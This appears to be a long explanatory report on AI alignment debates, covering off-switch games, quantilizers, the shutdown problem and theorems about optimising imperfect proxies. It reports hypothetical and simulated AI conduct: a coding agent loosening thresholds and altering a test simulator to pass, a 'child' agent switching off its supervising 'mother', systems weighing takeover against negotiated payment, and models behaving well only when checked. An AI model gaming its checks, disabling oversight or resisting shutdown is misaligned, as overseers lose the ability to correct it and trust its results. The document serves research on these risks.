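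He objects that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require. He expects the range and likelihood of such errors to narrow as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, much as they do in humans. This is a reasonable point about how often errors will occur, but it is less convincing about how bad they could be. An agent in a small simulated garden can do little harm whatever its goal is, so its failure may be mild mainly because its environment is so limited.

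### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

Russell's cancer example depends on a system that follows an instruction while ignoring what people obviously meant. Thorstad thinks this idea made more sense when designers were expected to write simple goals directly into machines. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models have a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit mistakes in how people state their goals.

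Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving all living humans tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because the aim would be to end suffering and save lives without causing unnecessary harm. GPT-4o also rejected the strategy of collecting keys without opening chests.

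The argument is strongest for instructions in ordinary language. A language model interprets "Cure cancer as quickly as possible" as a sentence, so what it has learned about human speech helps determine what it does. A person asked to fetch milk doesn't normally steal it, and a language model's training text contains enough about human behaviour to explain why. This is an advantage over a program that is given a number to maximise.

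Rewards during training, by contrast, strengthen whatever in the system produced a high-scoring shortcut, even if the system could explain that its designers didn't want the shortcut. Understanding what they want might help a system avoid such shortcuts, but it might equally help it find them. An AI system could know what people value and use that knowledge only to predict which answers they will approve of, much as a con artist uses an understanding of what the victim wants. Bensinger therefore says that a model's ability to pass ethics exams is not much evidence that superintelligent systems will be aligned.

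Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o can't show whether the model cares about people or has merely learned which answer they want to hear, because either kind of model would refuse to give them tumours. To tell the difference, researchers would need situations in which the two kinds of model would act differently. They could give a system a long task in which a harmful shortcut would raise its score and nobody mentions ethics, then compare what it does with what it says when asked about the same shortcut. They could also vary whether the system has reason to believe that anyone will check its behaviour. If it behaves well only when it expects a check, it probably isn't acting out of concern for people.

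It might also help if researchers tried to find where the system represents people's interests, altered that representation, and checked whether its choices changed. But a system whose only goal was approval would also use information about people's interests, so the experiment would need a case where approval was not at stake. Even a good result would support conclusions only about the kinds of situation tested.

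### Imperfect and catastrophic misalignment

The philosopher William MacAskill drew a related distinction in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, arguing that current AI systems are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. When a system flatters its users or ignores part of a request, it does something they don't want, but this is poor evidence that it would try to take over the world. MacAskill doesn't dismiss the danger, though, and says in a comment on Bensinger's reply that he has put existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on how it is defined.

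One argument for optimism is that developers can do things evolution couldn't. They can choose test environments that bring out bad behaviour, and they can train against a general desire for power, which evolution rewarded. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection. If people had carefully bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he expects that those humans would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks the process could plausibly keep working until their abilities were far beyond ours, though he expects it would eventually break down.

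MacAskill also thinks a system with bad goals could be safe if it disliked risk. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he suggested training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that a misaligned one would prefer a guaranteed modest payment to a gamble on taking over the world. He compared this to rich democracies, where rebellions are rare because people have too much to lose.

Risk aversion could make an AI system much less willing to attempt a takeover, even if its final goal is still to make paperclips. As an illustration, suppose people offer a system 10% of the resources it could get from a successful takeover, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it attempts a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If it is risk-averse and values an amount $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$, the offer is worth $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32,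 times as much to it as a successful takeover, so it needs a chance above about 32%. If it is more risk-averse and values $x$ at $x^{1/4}$, it needs a chance above about 56%.

Bensinger replies that leaving humans in charge can also be risky for an AI system. For example, they might build another, less cautious AI that threatens it. The system's chance of a successful takeover would also rise as it became more capable. In the calculation above, even the most cautious system rejects the payment once it is 60% confident of winning. A deal could still hold if the system valued keeping its promises, but Bensinger thinks AI systems are very unlikely to value this for its own sake. MacAskill responds to the worry that such deals might not be possible by saying that people should make sure they are.

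Bensinger agrees that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and he quotes Yudkowsky as asking only for good reason to believe that a very useful AI system won't kill everyone. He objects to the word "imperfect" because AI systems will keep finding new and better options, as people did when they invented sweeteners. He also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the 2025 book relies little on the fragility of value because current methods are unlikely to achieve even a near miss.

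MacAskill puts much of his hope in gradual progress. Humans might align a system slightly below human level, then use its labour to help align the next one, and so on. Bensinger compares this to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, the ruler's tests while a coup is impossible may not show what the general will do once a coup could succeed. MacAskill accepts that present work may not be enough, but he asks how anyone can be so confident that it won't be, especially if AI systems do much of the later research.

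## The view that the danger lies in pursuing a fixed goal without limit

Bensinger and MacAskill disagree about how close a trained system's goal will come to ours. A third group assumes the goal will be wrong somewhere, however good the training, and asks what the system will do when it pursues that goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that catastrophe tends to follow when a very capable system pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a company can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but such an objective doesn't limit how the system achieves the outcome.

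One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of power outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks once it noticed them, but it could not list every possible trick in advance. An agent that acted at random would do little harm, since it would struggle to get any change to the software accepted. The risk comes from the agent's competence, and Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with limited capability does better than one with none or one with a great deal.

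People who hold this view want to change either the fixed goal or the unlimited pursuit. Russell would build machines that are uncertain about the true objective and keep learning about it from people. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a system that picks a good plan at random instead of searching for the best one. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues recommend designs like Taylor's because they doubt that training before deployment can filter out every dangerous goal. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and calls for systems that don't maximise any objective function.

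### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell sees the off switch as the core of the control problem, because people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways too. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch because, as he puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, looks for conditions that would give a machine a reason to leave the switch alone.

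In their game, a machine is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do whatever is good for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

Some invented numbers, which don't come from the paper, show why waiting can be the best choice. Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth $+60$ with probability 0.6 and $-100$ with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

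$$0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times (-100) = -4.$$

If the machine waits, a person who knows which case is real will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth

$$0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 0 = 36.$$

The gain comes entirely from what the person knows. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth $-2$, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by contrasting her with a lightning strike, which carries no information about whether the machine's plan is good. An informed person's decision to press the switch is evidence that the plan is bad.

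They prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good. A machine that is certain the action is worth 60, however, gains nothing by waiting, because it expects 60 either way. If there is any chance that the person will press the switch by mistake, it does better to bypass her. On Russell's account, a fixed goal is dangerous because the machine has no doubt about its goal, so it can only treat a human objection as an error.

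### People who make mistakes

Sometimes a machine should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. They therefore extend the game to people who sometimes choose wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. Waiting for the person's decision is still better if the machine is uncertain enough and the person reliable enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

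In the invented example, if the person gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, waiting is worth $36 - 76\epsilon$. This is better than switching off unless she is wrong more than about 47% of the time. But if the machine becomes 99% sure that the action is worth $+60$, it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 1.7% of the time. A machine that learns more about its user needs her answers less and so defers to her less, which is fine only if it has learned the right things.

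The philosopher Sven Neth makes this objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), using an example adapted from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from $-10$ to $90$ to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Neth can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

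He also objects that a machine might not value information. The proof assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers may prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a machine can have reason to avoid evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine can't be certain that it will update correctly.

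Neth accepts that a machine should override a mistaken person if the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable. But Russell's proposal was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly, and they would now have to specify the machine's initial beliefs about those values, which is presumably just as hard. In another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. Neth warns that a machine may carry out the plan without asking if it is confident enough that people want it. Neth argues that such cases may not be rare, because people often send misleading signals about what they want, and that even one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic.

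*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person sees everything relevant, and shows that deferring to her may then be the wrong choice even if she is perfectly rational. In the invented example, suppose the machine can tell the good case from the bad one but the person can't. She knows only that the action is worth $-4$ on average, so she always stops it. Waiting for her is therefore worth 0, whereas acting only in the good case would be worth 36. She could take the machine's request as a sign that the action is good, but her approval would then be a weak check on the machine.

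These objections defeat the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, but they are weaker against the claim that uncertainty helps. A machine that is unsure what people value will often defer when a machine with a fixed goal would have no reason to. The worst remaining case is a machine that is confident and wrong about what people value, which a small error in its initial beliefs could produce.

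### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Taylor's design, the *quantilizer*, limits the search itself. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human would be likely to take in the same job. It ranks them by how well they score on its objective, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, illustrates what could go wrong with a system that trades shares for profit regardless of whether it crashes the market.

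Suppose $q$ is 0.01. The quantilizer discards 99% of ordinary trading behaviour, so each action it keeps becomes 100 times as likely as before. No action can become more than 100 times as likely, which gives the general limit

$$\text{expected harm} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm from ordinary actions}.$$

If one ordinary action in a million would crash the market, the quantilizer's chance of choosing such an action is at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. The chance is that high only if every market-crashing action is among the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit. The designers of a quantilizer don't need to know which actions are harmful, as long as ordinary traders rarely take them.

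A system that settles for "good enough" might still build a maximiser, since doing so can be a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would probably avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is bizarre by the standards of ordinary behaviour.

The method works poorly when harmful actions are common. *When to use quantilization* assumes that designers may overlook some possible failures when they write an objective, but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. If 1% of ordinary trades mislead a customer and those trades are the most profitable, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will mislead a customer every time. Small risks also add up, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A system that made 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of crashing the market, would have about a 63% chance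 of causing at least one crash, compared with about 1% for an ordinary trader making as many choices.

### The cost of limits, and competition

The rule that limits a quantilizer's harm also limits its benefits. If an ordinary researcher's next idea has a one in a billion chance of curing a cancer, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ can raise this to at most one in ten million. People want superintelligent systems largely because they might do things that no human knows how to do, and ordinary behaviour almost never includes such things. Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining a system's capabilities reduces the value it can produce.

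Uncertainty can also make a machine less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated machines with different amounts of uncertainty and found that, beyond a certain point, more of it increased a machine's incentive to wait but reduced its value to the user. The loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for systems that make complicated decisions. Asking also takes up people's time, which the basic game ignores. Rob gains only half a point by consulting Alice, so if the time and annoyance of answering outweigh that gain, Rob should book the hotel without asking.

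One reply is that accurate uncertainty does not make a machine less useful. In the simulation, value was highest when the machine's uncertainty matched its evidence, and fell when the designers added more uncertainty. An overconfident machine would be less useful and harder to correct. Designers can also apply limits selectively. Taylor suggests a version of the quantilizer that has a low impact in one chosen domain but can still have large effects elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues hope to avoid some of the loss by letting a system update its objective as it works, using feedback on its actions, questions about outcomes it is unsure of, and evidence from its surroundings about what people want.

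Firms would still be tempted to loosen the limits for commercial gain. Suppose one firm sells a trading system with $q = 0.01$ and a rival sells one with $q = 0.001$. The rival's system picks from more profitable actions, but its limit on harm is ten times weaker. Its customers keep the extra profit, while the harm from a market crash falls on everybody, so the careful firm loses business. The rival can then lose business to a firm that sells a maximiser.

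Grace's point that customers will notice minor problems before a catastrophe is a partial answer. It works for an assistant that keeps booking the wrong hotel, but much less well for a rare disaster. If a harm has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, most customers will never see it and have no reason to pay more for a safer product. A rule that applied to every firm would remove the competitive advantage of neglecting safety. Inspectors could check a number like $q$ fairly easily if the system really were a quantilizer, but a firm could call its product a quantilizer and still run a much harder search.

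### Whether a capable system would accept correction

Even a system with a limited goal, such as making a few trillion paperclips, has a reason to resist people who plan to shut it down before it finishes.

*The shutdown problem* (2024) describes the agent designers would like instead, one that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

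Rewarding a system for care doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simulated "child" agent that earns rewards for its own activity and for care, supervised by a "mother" who can interrupt it. When the researchers gave the child an action that disabled the mother, the child benefited from using it if the reward for care was less than about 82% of the reward for its own activity. With a high reward for its own activity, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs of each version in which she could stop it. In the versions in which she corrected it, the probability that it switched her off rounded to zero. This is a toy world, but it shows how an incentive to accept supervision can fail once the system has enough to gain from other rewards. To prevent this, the reward for care would have to grow along with the child's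 other rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their argument. In their game, the machine can learn what the person wants only by waiting for her decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants from that source and then decide for itself.

Supporters of the view can reply that these results concern agents that weigh correction against other rewards. A quantilizer doesn't have to value correction to allow it. If people in its job almost never disable their supervisor, it will rarely do so either, even if its objective gives that action a high score. A machine that aims at its user's good but is unsure what that is will also have some reason to leave its off switch alone.

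Both replies assume that developers can build the system described. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a supporter of risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem. A rough substitute is to get 100 plans from a model that imitates people and carry out the one with the highest score. If each plan has a one in a million chance of being harmful, the chance that any of the 100 is harmful is at most one in 10,000, the same limit as before. But this works only if the model's plans are as safe as those of the people it imitates.

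Today's developers often stop training early and then deploy a system without letting it learn further. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a system isn't explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective during deployment, so their theorems don't directly apply to it. It might still behave as if it were optimising one, and they leave the question of when such a system is safe to future work.

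## How much is lost when a slightly wrong goal is pursued hard

People who hold the three views disagree about how much value is lost when a capable system optimises for a slightly wrong goal. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have built mathematical models of this. The models are far simpler than the world, but they separate kinds of error that the general argument tends to treat as the same. In some of these papers, "catastrophe" has a formal meaning, usually that value falls below a stated level, which needn't involve anyone's death.

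### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of attributes. Their recommender example has four, including revenue and content diversity. People's utility, or how good a state of the world is by the true objective, rises with every attribute. A constraint, such as viewers' limited attention, prevents the system from raising them all at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system's proxy counts only some of the attributes, and the system raises it as high as the constraint allows.

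Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute such as diversity could still fall, the system could lower it, use the freed attention to raise revenue, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled. They call this result unsurprising and say it may not even be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

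In the recommender example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has every attribute at 5, for a utility of 20. A system that counts all four attributes but gets two of the weights wrong by a tenth, using 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9, chooses roughly 5.5, 5, 5 and 4.5. That gives a utility of 19.95, a loss of a quarter of 1%. A system that counts only the first two attributes leaves out half of what people care about. It chooses 7.07 for each of those two and zero for the others, which gives a utility of 14.1, a loss of 29%.

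The omission does more damage if people care about the product of the attributes rather than their sum. The best state is then worth 625 and the slightly lopsided one about 613, but the state with two attributes at zero is worth nothing. A missing value has the same effect in Yudkowsky's boredom example.

The loss can't grow without limit here, because a negative attribute uses up the budget just as a positive one does, and the system has no reason to push diversity below zero. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell covers worlds without this protection. Its main condition, called compactness, is that for any level of utility, however low, the possible states that are at least that good form a bounded region. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy,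 any optimisation method and any level of utility, there is a floor on the attributes low enough that optimising the proxy takes utility down to that level or below it. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a system can optimise without such a loss.

This result fails, for example, when utility is the sum of four attributes and the budget limits that same sum to, say, 20. A system whose goal omits two of the attributes can push those down to $-5$ each and raise the other two to 15 each, but people's utility is still 20. It stays the same however far the system takes this exchange.

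The result changes if each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before and each unit lost hurts more. Keep the budget of 20 and let utility be

$$U = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{-s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$. The best state again has every attribute at 5 and is worth about $-0.03$. If the system omits two attributes with a floor of $-5$, utility falls to $-297$. With a floor of $-10$ it falls to $-44{,}053$. The theorem therefore makes the size of the disaster depend on how far the neglected things can fall, which for something like the oxygen in the atmosphere is a long way.

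Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their result as conditions under which "any misalignment is costly", but the misalignment in their model always consists of leaving attributes out. In the same steep world, a system that has the right formula but multiplies its four terms by 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9 loses only a quarter of 1%. If it gives two of the attributes a hundredth of their proper weight, utility is still about $-0.14$. Their weight would have to fall to about two billionths before the system pushed them to a floor of $-5$. A tiny weight is enough to protect an attribute here because the attribute becomes so valuable when it is scarce, and the system's formula includes that rise in value. In this model, Grace is right to doubt that we can reason from missing values to slightly wrong ones.

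### Changing the proxy along the way

The theorem also assumes that people choose a proxy once and never intervene again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two ways of relaxing this.

One remedy is to make the system hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain. If the four attributes in the steep world start at 1, 3, 8 and 8 and the proxy counts the first two, the system evens those out to 2 and 2. Utility improves from $-0.42$ to $-0.27$, which is well short of the best possible but does no damage. This is difficult to achieve because designers would have to make the system leave alone many things they haven't listed.

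The other is to let people inspect the world at regular intervals, then replace the proxy or switch the system off. Inspections alone aren't enough, because between two of them a wasteful system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a minute gain in revenue. The only way to be sure of losing nothing is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only when it gains something by doing so. People can then put the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy, and while the world stays close to its present state, a higher proxy score means higher utility. They have to update the proxy before the world moves too far, so the system mustn't change things faster than they can react or interfere with their ability to give it a new proxy.

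Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy includes only the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the system leaves the rest alone. Starting from 1, 3, 8 and 8, the system first evens out the 1 and one of the 8s, giving 4.5, 3, 4.5 and 8. In the next round, it evens out the 3 and the remaining 8. After four rounds, all the attributes are at 5, although no proxy included more than two of them.

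This is a strong reason to think that correction can make up for a crude objective, but people in the model, unlike real people, always know how much each attribute matters. Their only problem is that they can't tell the system everything at once. Real people who haven't noticed that community well-being is falling won't think of adding it to the next proxy. The speed requirement is also hardest to meet for a superintelligent system, which is the case the original argument is about.

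### Counting everything but trading it off wrongly

Neth, who also criticised the off-switch argument, reviewed this model in 2026. According to Cross and colleagues, he found it insightful but thought it considered too few types of proxy. A proxy might respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value.

Suppose the system in the steep world maximises a plain weighted sum, with weights of 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9. This proxy counts every attribute almost equally, but it ignores that each extra unit is worth less. A unit of any attribute uses the same amount of the budget, so the system always does best by putting more into the first, which has the highest weight. With a floor of $-5$, it ends at 35, $-5$, $-5$ and $-5$, and utility is $-445$. This is worse than if the proxy had omitted two attributes. The same weighted sum did almost no harm in the recommender example, because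 the budget there limited the squares, so extreme states used up much more of it. People were safe mainly because of that limit, not because the proxy was good.

Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at different rates than people would. They prove that any system optimising such a proxy ends up on the frontier, where people can't have more of one attribute without having less of another. But for every point on the frontier, some such proxy leads the system there, so the worst proxy leads to the point that people like least.

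One example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Better ingredients cost more, so it must trade one against the other. One possible proxy rises with both but is highest when the agent serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Maximizing a proxy like this can lead to the worst possible outcome only if the space of outcomes has an unusual shape, such as a rhombus with a corner that is both on the frontier and as bad as any other available outcome.

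The theorem doesn't require the exchange rates to be nearly right, so it covers badly wrong proxies as well as slightly wrong ones, and the loss can be very different in the two cases. Cross and colleagues mention people who value $2a+b$ and a system that values $a+2b$. If $a$ and $b$ can add up to at most 10, the system puts everything into $b$, and people get 10 when they could have had 20. Now suppose people value $1.01a+b$ and the system values $a+1.01b$. The system still puts everything into $b$, while people would have put everything into $a$, but they get 10 instead of 10.1. So an outcome can be very different from the one people would have chosen without being much worse for them. The loss was enormous in the steep world because people's exchange rates changed drastically as something became scarce, while the proxy's rates stayed the same.

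### Being right about nearly every situation

To illustrate an error confined to a few situations, Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction while two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn. Turning slows a train down, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
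| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three settings out of four. To describe what happens as it becomes more capable, Cross and colleagues treat optimisation as a shift of probability towards states that score well. In one version, a state $x$ that had probability $p(x)$ and has score $g(x)$ ends up with a probability proportional to

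$$p(x)\,e^{k g(x)},$$

where $k$ is the optimisation pressure. If the four settings are equally likely to begin with, the chance of a crash is 25%. It rises to 31% when $k$ is 1, to 70% when $k$ is 10, and to more than 99% when $k$ is 50.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if strong optimisation drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the method of optimising. They then ask how strict a test of the agent's values would have to be to exclude all such proxies. If the world has finitely many states and people regard none of them as perfect, the agent must agree with people about every state, because a single error can be about the worst one. If people do regard some states as perfect, the test can be a little looser. A catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about all the perfect states as well as the worst state, because an agent that agreed with people about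 even one perfect state might end up there instead.

A railway with 20 switches has more than a million settings. A test that allowed an agent to be wrong about one setting in a million would pass an agent whose one error was to aim for a crash.

In a continuous world, where states shade into one another, no such test is strict enough. The test requires that the agent's value for a randomly sampled state will very probably be close to the human one. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass however small the allowed difference and however high the required probability. They take the human values and add a spike of high value at the worst state, so thin that random sampling will almost certainly miss it. Testing that exact state wouldn't help much, because the spike could go right beside it, where things are almost as bad.

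A thin spike is also harder for the system to find, but this may protect people less than it seems. Suppose that ordinary states all score 0.5 and that a disaster scoring 1 starts with a probability of one in a billion. By the formula above, the disaster becomes as likely as everything else put together when $k$ is about 41. If it starts at one in a billion billion, $k$ has to be about 83. Making the disaster a billion times rarer therefore only doubles the pressure needed. A system that tried states at random would still need about a billion times as many attempts to find it. But the rarity would protect people much less from a system that could work out where its high scores were.

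Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. They describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require an assumption about which values training tends to produce. There is evidence that trained models favour simple functions, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the function, and one can make the probability as large or as small as one likes by choosing the language. The theorem therefore doesn't estimate the risk, but it is a good argument against treating a test of sampled cases as a guarantee.

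### Rewarding a step on the way

Valuing a means as if it were an end is a less contrived error, because common training methods can produce it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues study an agent that moves around a loop of three states. It spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where it gets a reward of −1 for every step it stays. It can remain there or move in one step to the goal state, where it gets a large reward before returning to the common state.

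Suppose the reward at the goal is 20 and the agent needs 30 steps on average to leave the common state. A complete loop then takes 32 steps and earns 19, or about 0.59 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of $-1$, because reaching it is a sign of progress. Under the proxy, going round the loop earns about 0.66 per step, and staying in the intermediate state earns 1. So the agent stays there forever, and its true reward is $-1$ per step, the lowest average that any strategy can produce.

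The error is a tenth of the gap between the worst and best rewards, which makes $\beta$ about 0.11 in the blend of ends and means from the beginning of the report. Whether the error matters depends sharply on how long the agent has to wait to leave the common state. If leaving took only 18 steps, going round the loop would earn 1.05 per step on the proxy, so the agent would keep moving and lose nothing from the error. At 20 steps, the loop earns 0.95 per step, so the agent stops at the intermediate state.

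Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed amount of confusion between ends and means, however slight, the agent gets stuck if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. For smaller errors, their proof requires a more extreme environment. For $\beta = 0.01$, it requires a wait of more than 300 steps and a final reward of more than 90,000, although milder conditions may also be enough.

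The confusion can come from the way developers learn a reward from human choices. When people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, they tend to prefer the one heading somewhere good, but a standard method assumes they judge only what happens within each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that, if every clip covers a single step and there is enough data, the learned reward consists entirely of each state's value as a means to reaching later states, so $\beta$ is 1. In the 30-step example, the agent would then get stuck whenever the true reward at the goal was above about 1.04. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of this value and the true reward.

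The same pattern could occur wherever a valuable result is rare and the steps towards it are easy to repeat. One of their hypothetical examples is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might start by asking a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, and build up from there. An AI therapist that had learned to value these short successes could go on producing them indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming and provide no more of them. Another reverses the usual argument about off switches. An agent that people want to shut down might learn to value the steps towards shutdown, and so have a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

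The theorem covers only the three-state loop, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact blend. They also accept that the therapist's provider would fix the fault once it noticed. But another intermediate step might then replace the first and need its own fix.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer who can't list every fault in advance might try to give the system enough information about human preferences to avoid them all. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, gives a lower limit on how much information that would take.

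They explain the limit with a simplified case. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only a fraction $v$ of outcomes are safe. The outcomes fall at random into $L$ groups. Circumstances will make just one group attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The system will find out, and will then bring about whichever attainable outcome its proxy scores highest. To be safe, the designer has to make sure that a safe outcome has the top score in most of the groups, like someone preparing a contingency plan for every possible emergency. If the system is to reach a safe outcome with probability $V$, the proxy must contain at least

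$$L\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

bits of information about what people want. The general theorem has nearly the same form. In place of $L$ it has one divided by the best average chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, there are a billion groups, and the designer would accept an even chance of safety. The term in brackets is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. The designer would have to make at least 4 billion choices to supply them by choosing between pairs of outcomes.

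Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest specifying one might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. For the bracket to reach terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be unimaginably rarer than one in a thousand. This is plausible if an outcome is a raw stream of data, since nearly every random string of characters is gibberish.

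But a reader can tell sense from gibberish without a separate note about each string. The theorem depends on the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the system can't infer anything about one outcome from learning that another is bad. Grace's argument about learned faces relies on the opposite assumption. If the safe outcomes were those in which the electricity stayed on, one sentence would cover all billion groups.

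Marklund and colleagues name this as a limitation and partly relax it. In a second theorem, outcomes form clusters, and a system that knows the value of one outcome in a cluster knows the value of them all. They argue that the requirement could remain enormous, because similar outcomes are often attainable in the same circumstances, so the designer still has to plan for about as many contingencies. The theorem also still assumes that knowledge of one cluster reveals nothing about another. This excludes broad rules such as "don't injure people", which are most of what anyone would hope to teach. Trusting such rules too much is risky, though, since the coding agent in their paper met the rule about passing safety tests by altering the simulator. The theorem is best read as showing how much a system must generalise for a fixed objective to be safe.

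### Why some pressure can be better than none or a lot

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues give a more hopeful result about limited capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the ordinary behaviour of an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings, then let it move towards higher proxy scores but penalise every departure from that behaviour. They prove that even a proxy with very little information about human preferences can improve on the starting behaviour, if it is the right proxy and the pressure towards higher scores is suitably limited. The only other requirement is that some of the behaviours the agent might have started with are better than others.

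The penalty leads to the same formula that Cross and colleagues use for optimisation pressure, so a similar example works for both. Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 plans, of which 500 are worth 0.4 and 499 are worth 0.8, and the proxy scores all of these correctly. The remaining plan is a disaster worth 0, but the proxy scores it 1.

| Optimisation pressure $k$ | Average proxy score | Average true value |
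|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first, optimizing harder for the proxy score mostly moves the system from mediocre plans to good ones. Once the ordinary plans offer no further gains, optimizing harder moves it to a disastrous one. The score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would see no reason to stop.

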